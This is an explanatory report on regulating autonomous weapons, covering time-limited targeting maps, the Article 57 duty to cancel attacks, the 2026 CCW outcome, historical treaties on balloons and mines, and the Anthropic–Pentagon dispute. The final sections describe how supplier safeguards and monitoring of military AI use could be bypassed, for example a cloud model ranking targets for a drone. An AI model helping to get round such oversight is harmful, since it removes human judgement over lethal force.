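In the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (August 2026), Michael Carey, president of the American Society for AI, proposed a more detailed system of advance limits. He considers the requirement that a person approve every lethal attack "effectively dead" in Ukraine, because it assumes a communications link, time to decide and an operator with attention to spare. That claim goes too far, since he acknowledges that fibre-optic drones kept pilots in control under very heavy jamming, and Ukraine's defence ministry still says that a person decides to strike. His stronger point is that an operator who approves machine-generated targets within seconds may be giving formal approval without exercising judgement.

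Carey would attach human responsibility to decisions that commanders can make at a reasonable pace. One is which program to load into the weapon, which sets its target types, rules and level of autonomy. Commanders of warships with the Aegis air defence system already choose between such programs and do not approve each interception. But a drone may fly over a village, a friendly platoon and empty enemy ground in a single sortie, and one program will not suit all three.

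The commander divides the map into cells. Each cell gets a risk classification, a limit on autonomy and a time window, and each type of weapon gets a certified rating for what it can do reliably. In a cell without civilians or friendly troops, a weapon with a suitable rating may attack a defined type of target by itself. In a cell with a hospital, only a weapon with a higher rating may do so, and a person must decide for the others. The weapon changes its program when it crosses a boundary or when its clock reaches a set time, so it needs no message. When a window expires, the weapon switches to its most restrictive mode until somebody loads a new designation.

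Each boundary would be recorded with the name of the officer who set it and the time. After a mistaken strike, investigators could check whether that officer classified the cell correctly and whether the weapon's rating was justified. This is an advantage over an operator's hurried approval.

The scheme depends on the drone knowing where it is. Carey would deny certification to any system whose position is too uncertain for the cell. Suppose instead that planners keep the drone's full authority away from the edges of a square cell, by a margin equal to its position error *u*. If the cell has sides of length *L*, the share of it that remains is

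$$\left(1 - \frac{2u}{L}\right)^2$$

With one-kilometre cells, 64 per cent of the cell remains if the error is 100 metres, and 25 per cent if it is 250 metres. The inertial system described earlier builds up an error of 440 metres in five minutes, which leaves about 1 per cent. Five-kilometre cells would keep 68 per cent at that error, but a cell of that size is much more likely to contain a farm with people on it.

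Outdated maps are a harder problem, which Carey mentions only briefly, writing that "keeping them right as the battle moves" is part of the real work. For example, a reconnaissance aircraft sees no one at six in the evening in a village whose residents left a week ago. The staff classify the village as free of civilians and allow autonomous attacks on military trucks there from six until noon the next morning. At nine, several families drive back in vans and on tractors. A drone that took off at half past eight and lost its link soon afterwards reaches the village at half past nine. Its position and clock are correct and its rating is valid, so it is fully authorised to search the street, where it may mistake a van for a military truck.

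The expiry time will stop the drone at noon, which is no help at half past nine. An earlier expiry would help less than it seems, because information starts to age at the last look and not when the window opens. Suppose that families return to such villages after an average of ten days, and that a return is equally likely at any moment:

| Last look before the window opens | Length of window | Chance that someone has returned by the end |
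|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 6 hours | 7.2% |
| 12 hours | 3 hours | 6.1% |
| Just before | 6 hours | 2.5% |

Halving the window barely lowers the risk, while a new observation cuts it by almost two thirds. With 100 such cells and 12-hour-old information, about seven would be misclassified by noon. Time limits on the map would therefore work better if they ran from the last observation and staff could not start a window using old information. Carey expects software to become better than people at classifying cells in real time, but a drone without a link can't receive the corrected map.

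### The duty to cancel an attack

On the morning the families return, an officer watching from another aircraft might see them and want to stop the drone. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty supplementing the Geneva Conventions, requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. They must also take constant care to spare civilians.

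Lawyers generally don't read this as a ban on weapons that nobody can recall. When the United Kingdom ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that the duty to cancel applies only to people who have the authority to do so and are able to in practice. In the ICRC's 2005 study of customary law (rules that bind states whether or not they have joined a treaty), the duty is to do everything "feasible" to cancel or suspend an attack. A gun crew that fires a shell and then sees a bus approaching doesn't break the rule by failing to stop the shell.

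The officer in the example is in much the same position, though he may have more options than the gun crew. He can stop the launch of other drones that carry the same map. He may also be able to have the drone shot down, as the US Air Force did with its Reaper over Afghanistan in 2009.

If nobody can cancel the attack later, its legality depends more on the decision to launch. Article 57 also requires attackers to take feasible precautions in choosing their weapons. If a drone with a fibre-optic cable could do the same job, a commander would need a good reason to send one that no one can stop. The commander also has to consider how likely the facts are to change before impact. A shell may be in the air for a minute, but the families could come home at any time during a munition's six-hour window.

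This reading gives commanders an awkward incentive to send weapons without a camera link. Nothing "becomes apparent" to a force that isn't watching, so they might seem to escape the duty altogether. The usual reply is the duty of constant care, which Norway relied on in September when it criticised a draft that would only require people to determine that the use of a weapon would comply with the law. Norway read this to mean that a judgement before activation was enough. It said this would sometimes be true but not always, because constant care requires reassessment as circumstances change.

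Norway and Ireland wanted people to remain able to apply their judgements to the weapon while it operates. Singapore answered that this would amount to constant human control, contradict the idea of autonomy and be impossible in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds. Norway replied that it did not mean constant control, only that people must be able to apply a judgement to the weapon at the moment the law requires one.

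The drone over the village would have difficulty meeting Norway's version. If the families' return calls for a new judgement, somebody must be able to contact the drone, or its software must have a rule for the situation, such as holding fire whenever it detects civilian cars. An interceptor that operates for a few seconds over the sea would easily meet Norway's version. Britain, by contrast, stressed that Article 57 concerns expected effects and anticipated advantage, and that armed forces carry out such judgements through many kinds of control. Britain's position leaves much more room for limits set in advance.

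The disagreement also depends on what counts as one attack. One judgement before launch might cover a six-hour search with four missiles if the whole search is a single attack, but if each shot is a separate attack, three of the four may take place long after anyone last considered the facts. The ICRC speaks of controlling a weapon's effects "in the circumstances of a specific attack", and the longer the mission, the less natural it is to treat it as one attack.

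### What campaigners and governments want

The ICRC does not ask for a permanent communications link to the weapon. It told delegates that the law requires human control over a weapon's effects, but not necessarily direct control over the weapon itself. It therefore puts great weight on what a weapon may be used against. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed much the same two rules as Bode and Watts: autonomous weapons triggered by the presence of a person should be banned, and all others should be used only against objects that are military by nature. Other objects can lose their military status before the weapon strikes. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to ordinary use. The second rule partly makes up for the missing link, because the status of a tank or a warship seldom changes.

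Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that humans can't meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). The coalition argued in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that responsibility and accountability are possible only with meaningful human control. Four days before the Review Conference opened, it joined Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International in asking states for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026).

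Türkiye takes nearly the opposite position. According to the United Nations transcript, it joined the September consensus on the understanding that "control and human judgment" creates no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law. It pointed out that it has not joined Additional Protocol I, so Article 57 does not bind it as a treaty. It also said that the group's work should not be a step towards a legally binding instrument or the basis for one.

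Russia accepts human control in principle. According to the United Nations transcript of the preparatory meeting for the Review Conference, it called such control an important element in ensuring compliance with the law, but said that states should decide on its forms and methods. It also claimed that autonomous weapons have large humanitarian advantages. Under Russia's position, a state could declare that a fixed-route missile, a weapon given a map with time windows, or a munition with no time limit was under sufficient human control, and other states would have no agreed standard for challenging that claim.

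At the same meeting, the United States praised the final report, especially its explanation of control and human judgment. It wanted further work on how existing law applies, when modified weapons need review, and which specific measures support compliance. It proposed doing this through a multi-year mandate, technical and legal subgroups, and voluntary exchanges about national practice. Its statement neither endorsed nor ruled out a binding treaty. Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weakening the text.

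Support for negotiations has nevertheless grown. In August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, 66 of them parties to the CCW. By the end of the September session there were 76, including 70 of the treaty's 128 parties. Because decisions require consensus, this majority can't adopt anything on its own.

### Two more years

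The Review Conference ended in the early hours of 21 November 2026 by giving the group of experts a two-year mandate to develop an instrument. The group will also recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether it should become a binding protocol. The conference's president told reporters that delegates settled on "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate". Yeni Safak, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reported that most countries supported a binding agreement and that the United States and Russia opposed one.

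Izumi Nakamitsu, the United Nations disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible, according to A News. The UN secretary-general had wanted states to conclude a treaty by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and urged governments to act on a resolution from the previous month, in which 163 states called for negotiations. Stop Killer Robots described the mandate as watered down.

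The group's mandate is still stronger than the one from the previous Review Conference. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) describes that conference's decision to "consider proposals and elaborate" possible measures over ten days in 2022, when only 40 countries had called for new law. The group now has an agreed text to work from and an instrument to produce. But its members still disagree on the points that matter most for weapons nobody can reach, such as whether the control measures are obligatory and whether a judgement before launch is enough.

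Supporters of a ban could negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as governments did for anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Human Rights Watch recommended this in 2021. Such a treaty would not need the consent of Russia or the United States, but it would bind them only if they joined. Russia has called discussions in other forums counterproductive, and South Africa, which wants negotiations, warned in September against moving them outside the CCW.

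## Earlier treaties that wrote technical limits into law

Any instrument the Geneva group develops by 2028 will have to remain workable as weapons change. Diplomats have faced this problem since at least 1899. Some treaties banned a weapon partly because it was still too crude to aim. Others allowed a weapon only if it had a built-in limit, such as a timer that disarms it.

### Balloons that nobody could steer

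At a peace conference in The Hague in 1899, Russia proposed a ban on dropping explosives from balloons. Attack balloons had a poor record. When Austria besieged Venice in 1849, the wind blew some of its bomb-carrying balloons back over its own troops, as Ted Richard, a US military lawyer, recounts in the Lieber Institute's *Modern Attack Balloons and the 1907 Hague Balloons Declaration* (2026).

A subcommittee voted almost unanimously for a permanent ban. A week later an American delegate, Captain William Crozier, proposed limiting it to five years. According to *The Two Hague Conferences*, a history from the period, he agreed that existing balloons should be banned because nobody could steer them, they carried little, and their explosives would fall on soldiers and civilians alike. But he argued that a steerable balloon might strike at the decisive point of a battle, end it sooner and spare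 everyone elsewhere. Since nobody had any experience of such a weapon, he asked the delegates to "confine our action within the limits of our knowledge" and revisit the question later.

Russia sought a ten-year ban, but the conference adopted the five-year term Crozier had proposed. Richard notes that one later commentator credited Crozier with trying hard to make the ban permanent, while another described the American delegation as perhaps the most active opponent of permanence. The debates support the second account. Crozier had voted for a permanent ban in the subcommittee before changing his mind, which may explain the confusion.

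The ICRC's text of *Declaration (IV,1), to Prohibit, for the Term of Five Years, the Launching* prohibited "the launching of projectiles and explosives from balloons", or by similar new methods. The declaration expired on 4 September 1905, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the discharge of projectiles and explosives*.

By the second Hague conference, in 1907, the weakness was disappearing. During the conference, delegates heard that a German airship had reached 30 miles an hour and that the French prime minister had spent two hours flying around Paris in another. Belgium proposed a five-year renewal. Britain had the period extended to the end of a third peace conference, and the renewal passed by 29 votes to 8, with 7 abstentions. France, the leading air power, voted against it, as did Germany and Russia. Japan abstained because the great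 powers disagreed and it saw little use in binding itself towards only some of them. Britain and the United States, which had hardly any military aircraft, voted in favour.

The third conference never met, so the 1907 declaration is still formally in force. It has never applied in a war. Its terms say it stops binding its parties once a state that is not a party joins the fighting, and France, Germany and Russia never became parties. In 1942 the US War Department announced that the declaration "is not binding and will not be observed".

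Two years later Japan, which had not joined either, began releasing about 9,000 balloons with bombs towards North America. Like the balloons Crozier had described, they drifted wherever the wind took them. One killed a pregnant woman and five children on a picnic in Oregon, the only deaths the balloons caused. Ukraine has since sent balloons into Russia with satellite-navigation triggers, which in theory let it choose where the bombs drop if the wind carries the balloon there. Neither country is a party, but China and the United States are. Richard wants Washington to withdraw formally so that it can use such weapons without a legal dispute.

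According to an ICRC note copied in lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (IV,1) prohibiting Projectiles from Balloons, 1899*, the attempt to make the ban permanent led delegates in 1907 to extend the existing rule against bombarding undefended towns to bombardment "by whatever means". That rule doesn't depend on how well aircraft can be steered, so better aircraft could not make it obsolete. It was also much narrower than the ban, since it left defended towns open to attack from the air.

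Crozier's time limit made states reconsider the 1899 ban once they knew more, as he wanted, but it also made leaving easy. If the ban had been permanent, France and Germany would have had to withdraw from it openly to build bombing airships. Instead, they could just decline to sign the renewal.

### Mines that had to become harmless within an hour

Contact mines explode when a ship strikes them. In the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–1905, both navies laid them in large numbers. Storms and badly designed moorings set some of them adrift, and they sank merchant ships from neutral countries, according to the Naval Submarine League. China told the 1907 Hague conference that mines had killed between 500 and 600 of its civilians. The historian Richard Dunley, in *Mines*, calls early mines the most basic form of autonomous weapon, because a mechanical device fired the charge with no person involved.

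Hague Convention VIII was a compromise between Britain, which wanted to ban mines, and Germany and the United States, which opposed a ban. In the text published by the U.S. State Department, the convention forbids unanchored contact mines unless they disarm themselves within an hour after the person who laid them "ceases to control them". Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes must become harmless once they have missed.

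The one-hour rule is the closest precedent for a rule about weapons that lose contact. The hour starts when control ends, regardless of why it ended or what the person intended. The rule also limits the area at risk. In a current of four kilometres an hour, a mine can drift about four kilometres before it has to be harmless. A drone can cover that distance in two minutes, so it would need a much shorter time limit.

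Another article of the convention bans laying mines off an enemy's coast with the "sole object" of intercepting commercial shipping. Because this rule depends on intention, a navy could get around it by claiming any other purpose, as the commentary in lagen.nu's *Hague Convention (VIII) on Submarine Mines, 1907* (1907) points out. The commentary describes only two articles as clear, the one with the technical limits and the one requiring states to remove their mines after the war. An inspector can check a technical limit by putting a captured mine in a tank and waiting an hour, but there is no such test for the purpose of a minefield.

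The convention had other gaps. States that lacked suitable mines promised to convert their stocks "as soon as possible", with no deadline. The rules applied only if every country in a war was a party. Bulgaria, which entered the First World War in 1915, had signed but not ratified the convention, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention relative to the laying of automatic submarine contact mines* (1907). The convention has never strictly applied in any war. Governments had also agreed to reopen the question six months before its first seven years ran out, but that date fell in July 1916, when many of them were at war with each other.

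Warring states complied poorly with the spirit of the convention in the First World War. Germany laid mines from the start with little regard for neutral shipping, Dunley writes. The British prime minister, Herbert Asquith, had called mines "a hellish device", but by October 1914 he was ordering their use "on a Napoleonic scale". That month the lawyer A. Pearce Higgins said the convention gave neutral ships little or no protection, according to a newspaper report in Papers Past.

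We know less about compliance with the one-hour rule. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Naval Mining and Naval Mines* (1925) reports that German submarines mostly laid moored contact mines off the English coast, and that the British found drifting mines only occasionally. A drifting mine might have broken its mooring, or a crew might have set it adrift, which was lawful if the mine disarmed itself in time. Nobody could tell whether a mine complied with the rule without examining its firing mechanism. The small number of drifting mines is also weak evidence of compliance, because navies had another reason to avoid using them: they drift unpredictably and can endanger the navy that releases them.

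By the Second World War, navies were laying many seabed mines that reacted to a ship's magnetic field or noise. The convention covers only contact mines, and *Beyond Hague VIII* (Letts, 2014) notes that, on a strict reading, these newer mines were outside it. A navy could therefore comply with the one-hour rule and still lay thousands of mines that stayed dangerous for years.

The principle behind the rule has lasted better than the wording. Letts includes it among the principles that still inform the law of naval mines: a state must keep some control over its mines or be able to make them safe if it loses control. The San Remo Manual, a 1995 text by a group of legal experts rather than a treaty, applies the one-hour limit to all free-floating mines, whatever sets them off. According to *The Naval Minefield of Customary International Humanitarian Law*, the 1907 convention is still the only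 treaty specifically on non-nuclear naval mines, although there have been 24 separate mining episodes since 1945.

### Land mines with a timer and a battery

Artillery and aircraft can scatter mines over ground that no soldier has visited, so nobody can fence off the minefield or map each mine. When states revised the CCW's protocol on mines in 1996, they relied on the fact that an electronic timer can blow up a mine after a set period, and that a battery-powered mine stops working when its battery runs down.

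UNMAS's *Amended Protocol II* requires mines to "strictly comply" with a technical annex. Under the annex, no more than 10 per cent of activated anti-personnel mines delivered from a distance may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each of these mines must also have a backup that deactivates it, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days. The same standards apply to anti-personnel mines that soldiers lay by hand, unless the minefield is fenced, marked and monitored.

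Suppose an army scatters 10,000 of these mines and all activate. Up to 1,000 may still be there after 30 days, and up to ten may still work after 120. The backup therefore has to succeed in 99 per cent of the cases where the timer fails. That is plausible only if the two features fail for different reasons. A battery running down meets this condition fairly well because it runs down whether or not the timer works. The other 990 mines no longer function, but they still contain explosive. Clearance teams can't tell them from the ten live ones by looking, so they have to treat every one as dangerous.

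These figures are precise but hard to check. Suppose a tester wants to be 95 per cent sure that no more than one mine in 1,000 still works after 120 days, and finds no working mine in the sample. The sample size *n* must satisfy

$$0.999^{\,n} \le 0.05$$

which gives about 3,000 mines, each left for 120 days. A manufacturer could do this. A foreign government would rarely get hold of 3,000 of another country's mines, and the protocol provides for no inspections. For the 10 per cent limit, 29 mines without a failure would be enough.

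Some states could not afford to replace their mines at once. The annex lets a state defer compliance for up to nine years for mines it made before the protocol took effect, whereas the 1907 convention set no deadline. Belarus invoked this deferral in 2004, according to the Dutch Treaty Database.

The limits are still in force, but a stricter rule now binds most countries. In 1997, governments that considered the protocol too weak adopted the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines whether or not they destroy themselves. The percentages still bind parties to the protocol that are outside the convention, including the United States, Russia and China.

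States negotiating by consensus agreed only on loose technical limits for anti-vehicle mines. The protocol requires remotely delivered ones to have a self-destruction or similar mechanism, with a backup, only "to the extent feasible", and it sets no reliability percentages. States later tried to tighten the rules but agreed on no new protocol. In 2006, a mine's "active life" was one of the two most controversial points, according to a text from the talks published by UNODA.

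### The submunitions that a ban left out

Cluster munitions open in the air and scatter small explosive charges, called submunitions, over a wide area. Many fail to explode and lie in the ground for years. The Convention on Cluster Munitions, adopted in 2008, bans them but leaves out weapons whose design is supposed to avoid both problems. Under Article 2, a munition escapes the ban on this ground only if it meets all five conditions:

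| Condition in Article 2 | Problem it addresses | Can an inspector check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than ten submunitions | Explosions over a wide area | Yes, by counting |
| Each weighs more than four kilograms | Large numbers of small bomblets | Yes, by weighing |
| Each can detect and engage a single target object | Explosions where there is no target | Partly; the sensor is visible, but not how well it distinguishes targets |
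| Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism | Unexploded remnants | Its presence, yes; its reliability only with many tests |
| Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature | Remnants that stay dangerous | Its presence, yes; its reliability only with many tests |

The drafters set no maximum failure rate. Applying one would have depended on test results, unlike applying a limit on the number of submunitions. During the negotiations some governments wanted to exempt submunitions that seldom failed, but experience in Lebanon weakened their case. Israel used the M85 submunition there in 2006, and some versions had a self-destruct fuse. Tests had suggested that about 1 per cent would fail, but a Norwegian-led investigation put the rate in the field at around 10 per cent.

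The German SMArt 155 artillery shell, which meets the conditions, releases two submunitions that scan the ground as they fall and fire at a vehicle if they detect one. The gunners choose the area, but the sensor selects the vehicle. In 2008 diplomats treated this ability, which the third condition requires, as a safeguard, because a submunition that searches for a tank is less likely to explode over an empty field. Under paragraph 25 of the GGE's report, the same ability is a reason for including a weapon. Both treatments make sense, since the alternative in 2008 was a bomblet that couldn't detect targets. But Article 2 requires only that a submunition be designed to find a single object, and sets no standard for distinguishing a tank from a bus.

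The ban has worked for states that accepted it. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2026) reports no confirmed use by any party since 2008. The ban has had much less effect elsewhere. Cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, most of them in Ukraine. Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine, which are not parties, used the weapons between mid-2025 and mid-2026. Reuters' *Cluster bomb casualties near record, driven by war in Ukraine* mentions evidence of new production in nine countries. The treaty has 112 parties, and Lithuania became the first to leave in March 2025. It is hard to credit the five conditions with much of the parties' record, because nearly all parties could comply simply by giving up cluster munitions.

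### When a built-in limit lasts

These cases suggest that a rule based on a technology's current weakness lapses when that weakness is overcome, while a rule that requires a built-in limit can survive the improvement if states can verify the limit and accept the military disadvantage. The balloon declaration fits the first pattern well. A bomb falling from a balloon is about the easiest violation to see, but France and Germany stopped supporting the ban once airships could be steered, because it now meant giving up a military advantage.

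The limits on drifting mines and scattered land mines have survived for decades, although neither is cheap or easy to verify in wartime. They probably survived partly because they also help the side using the weapon. An army may want to advance across its own minefield a month later, and a navy doesn't want live mines drifting into its harbours. But the owner of an anti-vehicle mine that blocks a border road may want it to work for years, which may be partly why its active life was so hard to agree on. Dunley draws a related conclusion from 1907, that arms control succeeds only if the disadvantages of using a weapon outweigh the benefits and states can see enough of each other's conduct to trust the agreement.

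The one-hour rule has lasted 119 years, but it did little to protect shipping in either world war, partly because its wording let navies avoid it by changing what set off the mine. The San Remo Manual fixed this by applying the rule to any free-floating mine, since drifting is what made these mines dangerous to passing ships. The GGE's self-deactivation measure likewise concerns what a weapon does, regardless of its sensors or software.

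## Whether practical limits should shape autonomous weapons policy

Governments can treat the current limits of autonomous weapons as a reason to wait, a reason for restraint, or a military problem to solve. They can also set those limits aside and regulate people instead, or make some of the limits compulsory. Each position has serious supporters, and several were at odds in a 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and one of its AI suppliers.

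### Waiting for the technology

The case for waiting is that anyone writing a rule now has to guess at the danger and the remedy. Software still misses tanks that pilots can see, so commanders keep people involved without a rule requiring it. AI also changes faster than diplomats negotiate. Russia's opposition to new preventive restrictions is close to this position. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, want arms control for military AI but concede that "the timing for AI arms control may not be now", because governments are still working out what they want from the technology. They point to confidence-building measures, in which rivals share information about their research without agreeing to limit anything.

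Americans for Responsible Innovation replies that delay makes rules harder to impose. Once a weapon is in procurement, people have a stake in it, and armed forces adapt their doctrine to what it can do. France and Germany dropped out of the balloon ban just as airships became useful. The case for waiting is stronger for details. Negotiators have little basis for setting a maximum error rate by 2028, but they don't need a forecast to require that commanders know which of their weapons can choose targets.

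### Restraint because the software fails

Americans for Responsible Innovation thinks current software is too unpredictable to fire without a person. Older systems such as Aegis and Patriot follow rules written by engineers, so engineers can trace what went wrong after an accident. A trained network has no such rules, and it can be wrong while reporting high confidence when its surroundings are unfamiliar. The group wants Congress to guarantee a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous lethal attack. Commanders could waive the requirement, and defensive systems that have to react faster would be exempt.

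But human operators make mistakes too, and once software makes fewer, the error rates become a reason to use it. Supporters of restraint can answer that autonomy can also increase the number of attacks. Suppose operators carry out 100 attacks a week and eight hit the wrong object. If software errs half as often but lets the same force make 400 attacks a week, it will hit 16 wrong objects instead of eight, and 384 right ones instead of 92. Accuracy tests cannot determine whether that exchange is acceptable.

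### Autonomy because the link will fail

Armed forces that expect jamming have a reason to want autonomous weapons, which can keep operating when communications are lost. Americans for Responsible Innovation opposes removing people from lethal decisions, but calls lost communications the strongest operational case for removing them. Rivals are also developing autonomous weapons. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes the V2U, a Russian loitering munition that can operate without a radio link and reportedly uses AI to select targets.

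The same group points out that nobody can recall a weapon that is out of contact, so the risk of an unintended attack or escalation is greatest when contact is lost. Military necessity also justifies less autonomy than it first appears to, because a fixed route, a cable or terminal guidance is often enough. The hard case is a moving target inside a wide jammed area. Even there, if a weapon starts choosing targets when it loses contact, the enemy's jamming influences where that happens. For example, a crew that jams drones to protect a town could cause them to start choosing targets unsupervised while they are above it.

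The proposed five-second rule has the same problem. Nobody can use those five seconds without a link to the weapon, so operating it would depend on the commander's waiver. Under constant jamming, waivers could become routine.

### Responsibility regardless of capability

The ICRC and Stop Killer Robots base their argument on human responsibility rather than on what machines can do. The law places duties on commanders and states, and courts cannot try a drone, so someone must be able to foresee and limit what a weapon does. This argument is the most durable of the five because it holds however good the weapon's software becomes.

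A defence ministry can make an officer responsible for every weapon on paper without giving that officer the information or the means to affect what the weapon does. The officer can then be blamed for a weapon that nobody controls. Russia accepts human control in principle but wants each state to decide its form, so accepting the principle commits it to little. Also, if software made clearly fewer mistakes than people, requiring a person to choose each target would lead to more deaths. Supporters of human responsibility can answer that a person need only set bounds within which the results are foreseeable, but someone would still have to define those bounds.

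### Compulsory limits with a review date

Several proposals would set such bounds. The Geneva drafts listed limits on area and duration, and self-deactivation. Carey's map includes permissions that expire. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants systems certified before the Pentagon awards a contract, based on a standard document that lists a system's tests, training data, known failures and suitable uses. Regular reviews could adjust the limits as the technology changes.

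A compulsory limit handicaps the states that obey it, and a review gives them a chance to leave. Drafters can partly solve the second problem by keeping the rule in force until the parties agree on a replacement. The 1907 balloon declaration more or less works that way, though it never bound the powers that refused to join. The handicap is harder to deal with, because states will accept it only if they can tell whether their rivals have accepted it too.

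### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic makes Claude, a large language model that can also carry out tasks when it has access to tools. American defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked the company to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the department's secretary, gave the company three days to agree.

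Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that frontier AI systems, the most capable general models, were not reliable enough to power them. He offered to work with the department on making these systems more reliable. The same day, according to AP, the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it did not want to use AI to develop autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement" and would not let the company dictate limits. Neither side was publicly asking for such a weapon, so the dispute was largely about who would decide if the department wanted one later.

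Amodei's statement gives no error rate and no standard for a model to meet. In earlier emails he had told the department that the limits came from how Anthropic's models behaved, including how they failed. The department hardly disputed this. Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable", and the memo that later justified blacklisting Anthropic described AI models as "acutely vulnerable to manipulation". These statements support caution, but they cannot replace published tests.

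The claim is also narrow, because a drone can steer itself into a tank using a small image-recognition network and no language model. Doubts about Claude are therefore weak evidence about whether such a network is good enough against targets such as warships at sea.

Amodei's second argument is about oversight and doesn't depend on reliability. He wrote in his statement that, without proper oversight, autonomous weapons can't be relied on to show the judgement of professional troops. In remarks broadcast by WBUR (2026), he asked how anyone would oversee a large army of drones if no human soldiers decided whom to shoot. Better models wouldn't resolve that question, and might make it more pressing because they could make such an army possible.

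Anthropic could not have enforced its restriction. The court found that the restriction was purely contractual and that the company couldn't see the department's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once it was deployed. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, says Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception. If that is accurate, his objection was fair, because an air defence crew can't wait for a supplier to approve an exception.

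### OpenAI's cloud

The day after Hegseth's deadline, OpenAI published the terms of its own deal in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). OpenAI names autonomous weapons as a red line too, but relies mainly on controlling where the model runs. The model stays in data centres, and the department uses it over a network. OpenAI doesn't install it on "edge devices", which would include a computer on a drone, and argues that fully autonomous weapons would need the model installed on such a device. OpenAI also runs its own safety software, has cleared staff involved, and says it can check independently that nobody crosses its red lines. If these terms work as described, OpenAI can see much more of how the department uses its model than Anthropic could.

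The argument holds for weapons that must choose targets without a link, but not for those that stay connected. A drone could send its pictures to a data centre, where a model picks out a vehicle and sends back a mark for the drone's terminal guidance to follow. No person would have chosen the target, so the weapon would be autonomous under the Pentagon's definition, even if it carried only a tracker. Under the cloud-only rule, jamming would stop this arrangement, but an enemy without jammers would have no such protection. People could also use a cloud model to draw up target lists or write targeting software that they then load onto a weapon.

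OpenAI's safety software might catch such requests. But a request to rank ten vehicles for attack looks much the same whether or not an officer will review the answer.

The contract bars the department from using the model to "independently direct autonomous weapons" wherever law, regulation or department policy "requires human control". This may exclude very little, because Directive 3000.09 calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a looser phrase, and lets senior officials approve autonomous weapons. OpenAI says the contract locks in current policies even if the department later changes them. But the published extract dates the directive only in a sentence about testing, not in the one about human control. Unpublished clauses may settle whether later policy changes would affect the human control restriction.

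Whether practical limits should shape autonomous weapons policy matters because that policy may already be changing. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reported that a January memo on AI had apparently removed the requirement for human judgement. OpenAI's contract still cited the 2023 directive weeks later, so the memo probably did not repeal it.

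The arguments would fare differently as the technology changes:

| Argument | If models become reliable | If a model runs on the weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: models are too unreliable | Lapses, although nobody has agreed on a standard | Still applies to an unreliable model, but the company couldn't see the use or stop it |
| Anthropic: nobody would oversee the weapons | Still applies | Still applies, and oversight is harder without a link |
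| OpenAI: the model stays in the cloud | Still applies | Lapses, leaving only the contract and whatever safeguards still work on board |
| The Pentagon: any lawful use | Still applies, and more uses may become lawful as errors fall | Still applies |

### Where the dispute stands

On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk. Hegseth's department then issued formal designations under two laws. Anthropic challenged them in separate courts, and the results conflict.

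In August, the California court struck down the designation under a law on sabotage by an "adversary". It found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, although the department remained free to choose another supplier. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation 2–1. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law behind that designation covers risks from "any person". The majority held that this law requires no hostile intent. The dissenting judge would have required malice, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Neither court decided whether AI models are reliable enough to control weapons.

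On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the court had not announced a decision, and Morse thought a rehearing likely (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). That day Michael told CNBC that the company was "definitely" still a risk and that the Pentagon did not use Claude for "war activities", according to a Freedom Bunker blog post, *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He complained that the company's terms ruled out weapons development and battlefield management, a broader set of limits than the two restrictions the California court described.

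In the appeals ruling, the majority accepted that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations, even if the company can't change the model after delivery. So a supplier that trains its model to refuse to select targets might lose its defence business. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that seventeen former national security officials warned the court that developers could not keep safety commitments if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes could lead to a designation. If Congress required the same limit of every supplier, no company would have to take that risk alone.

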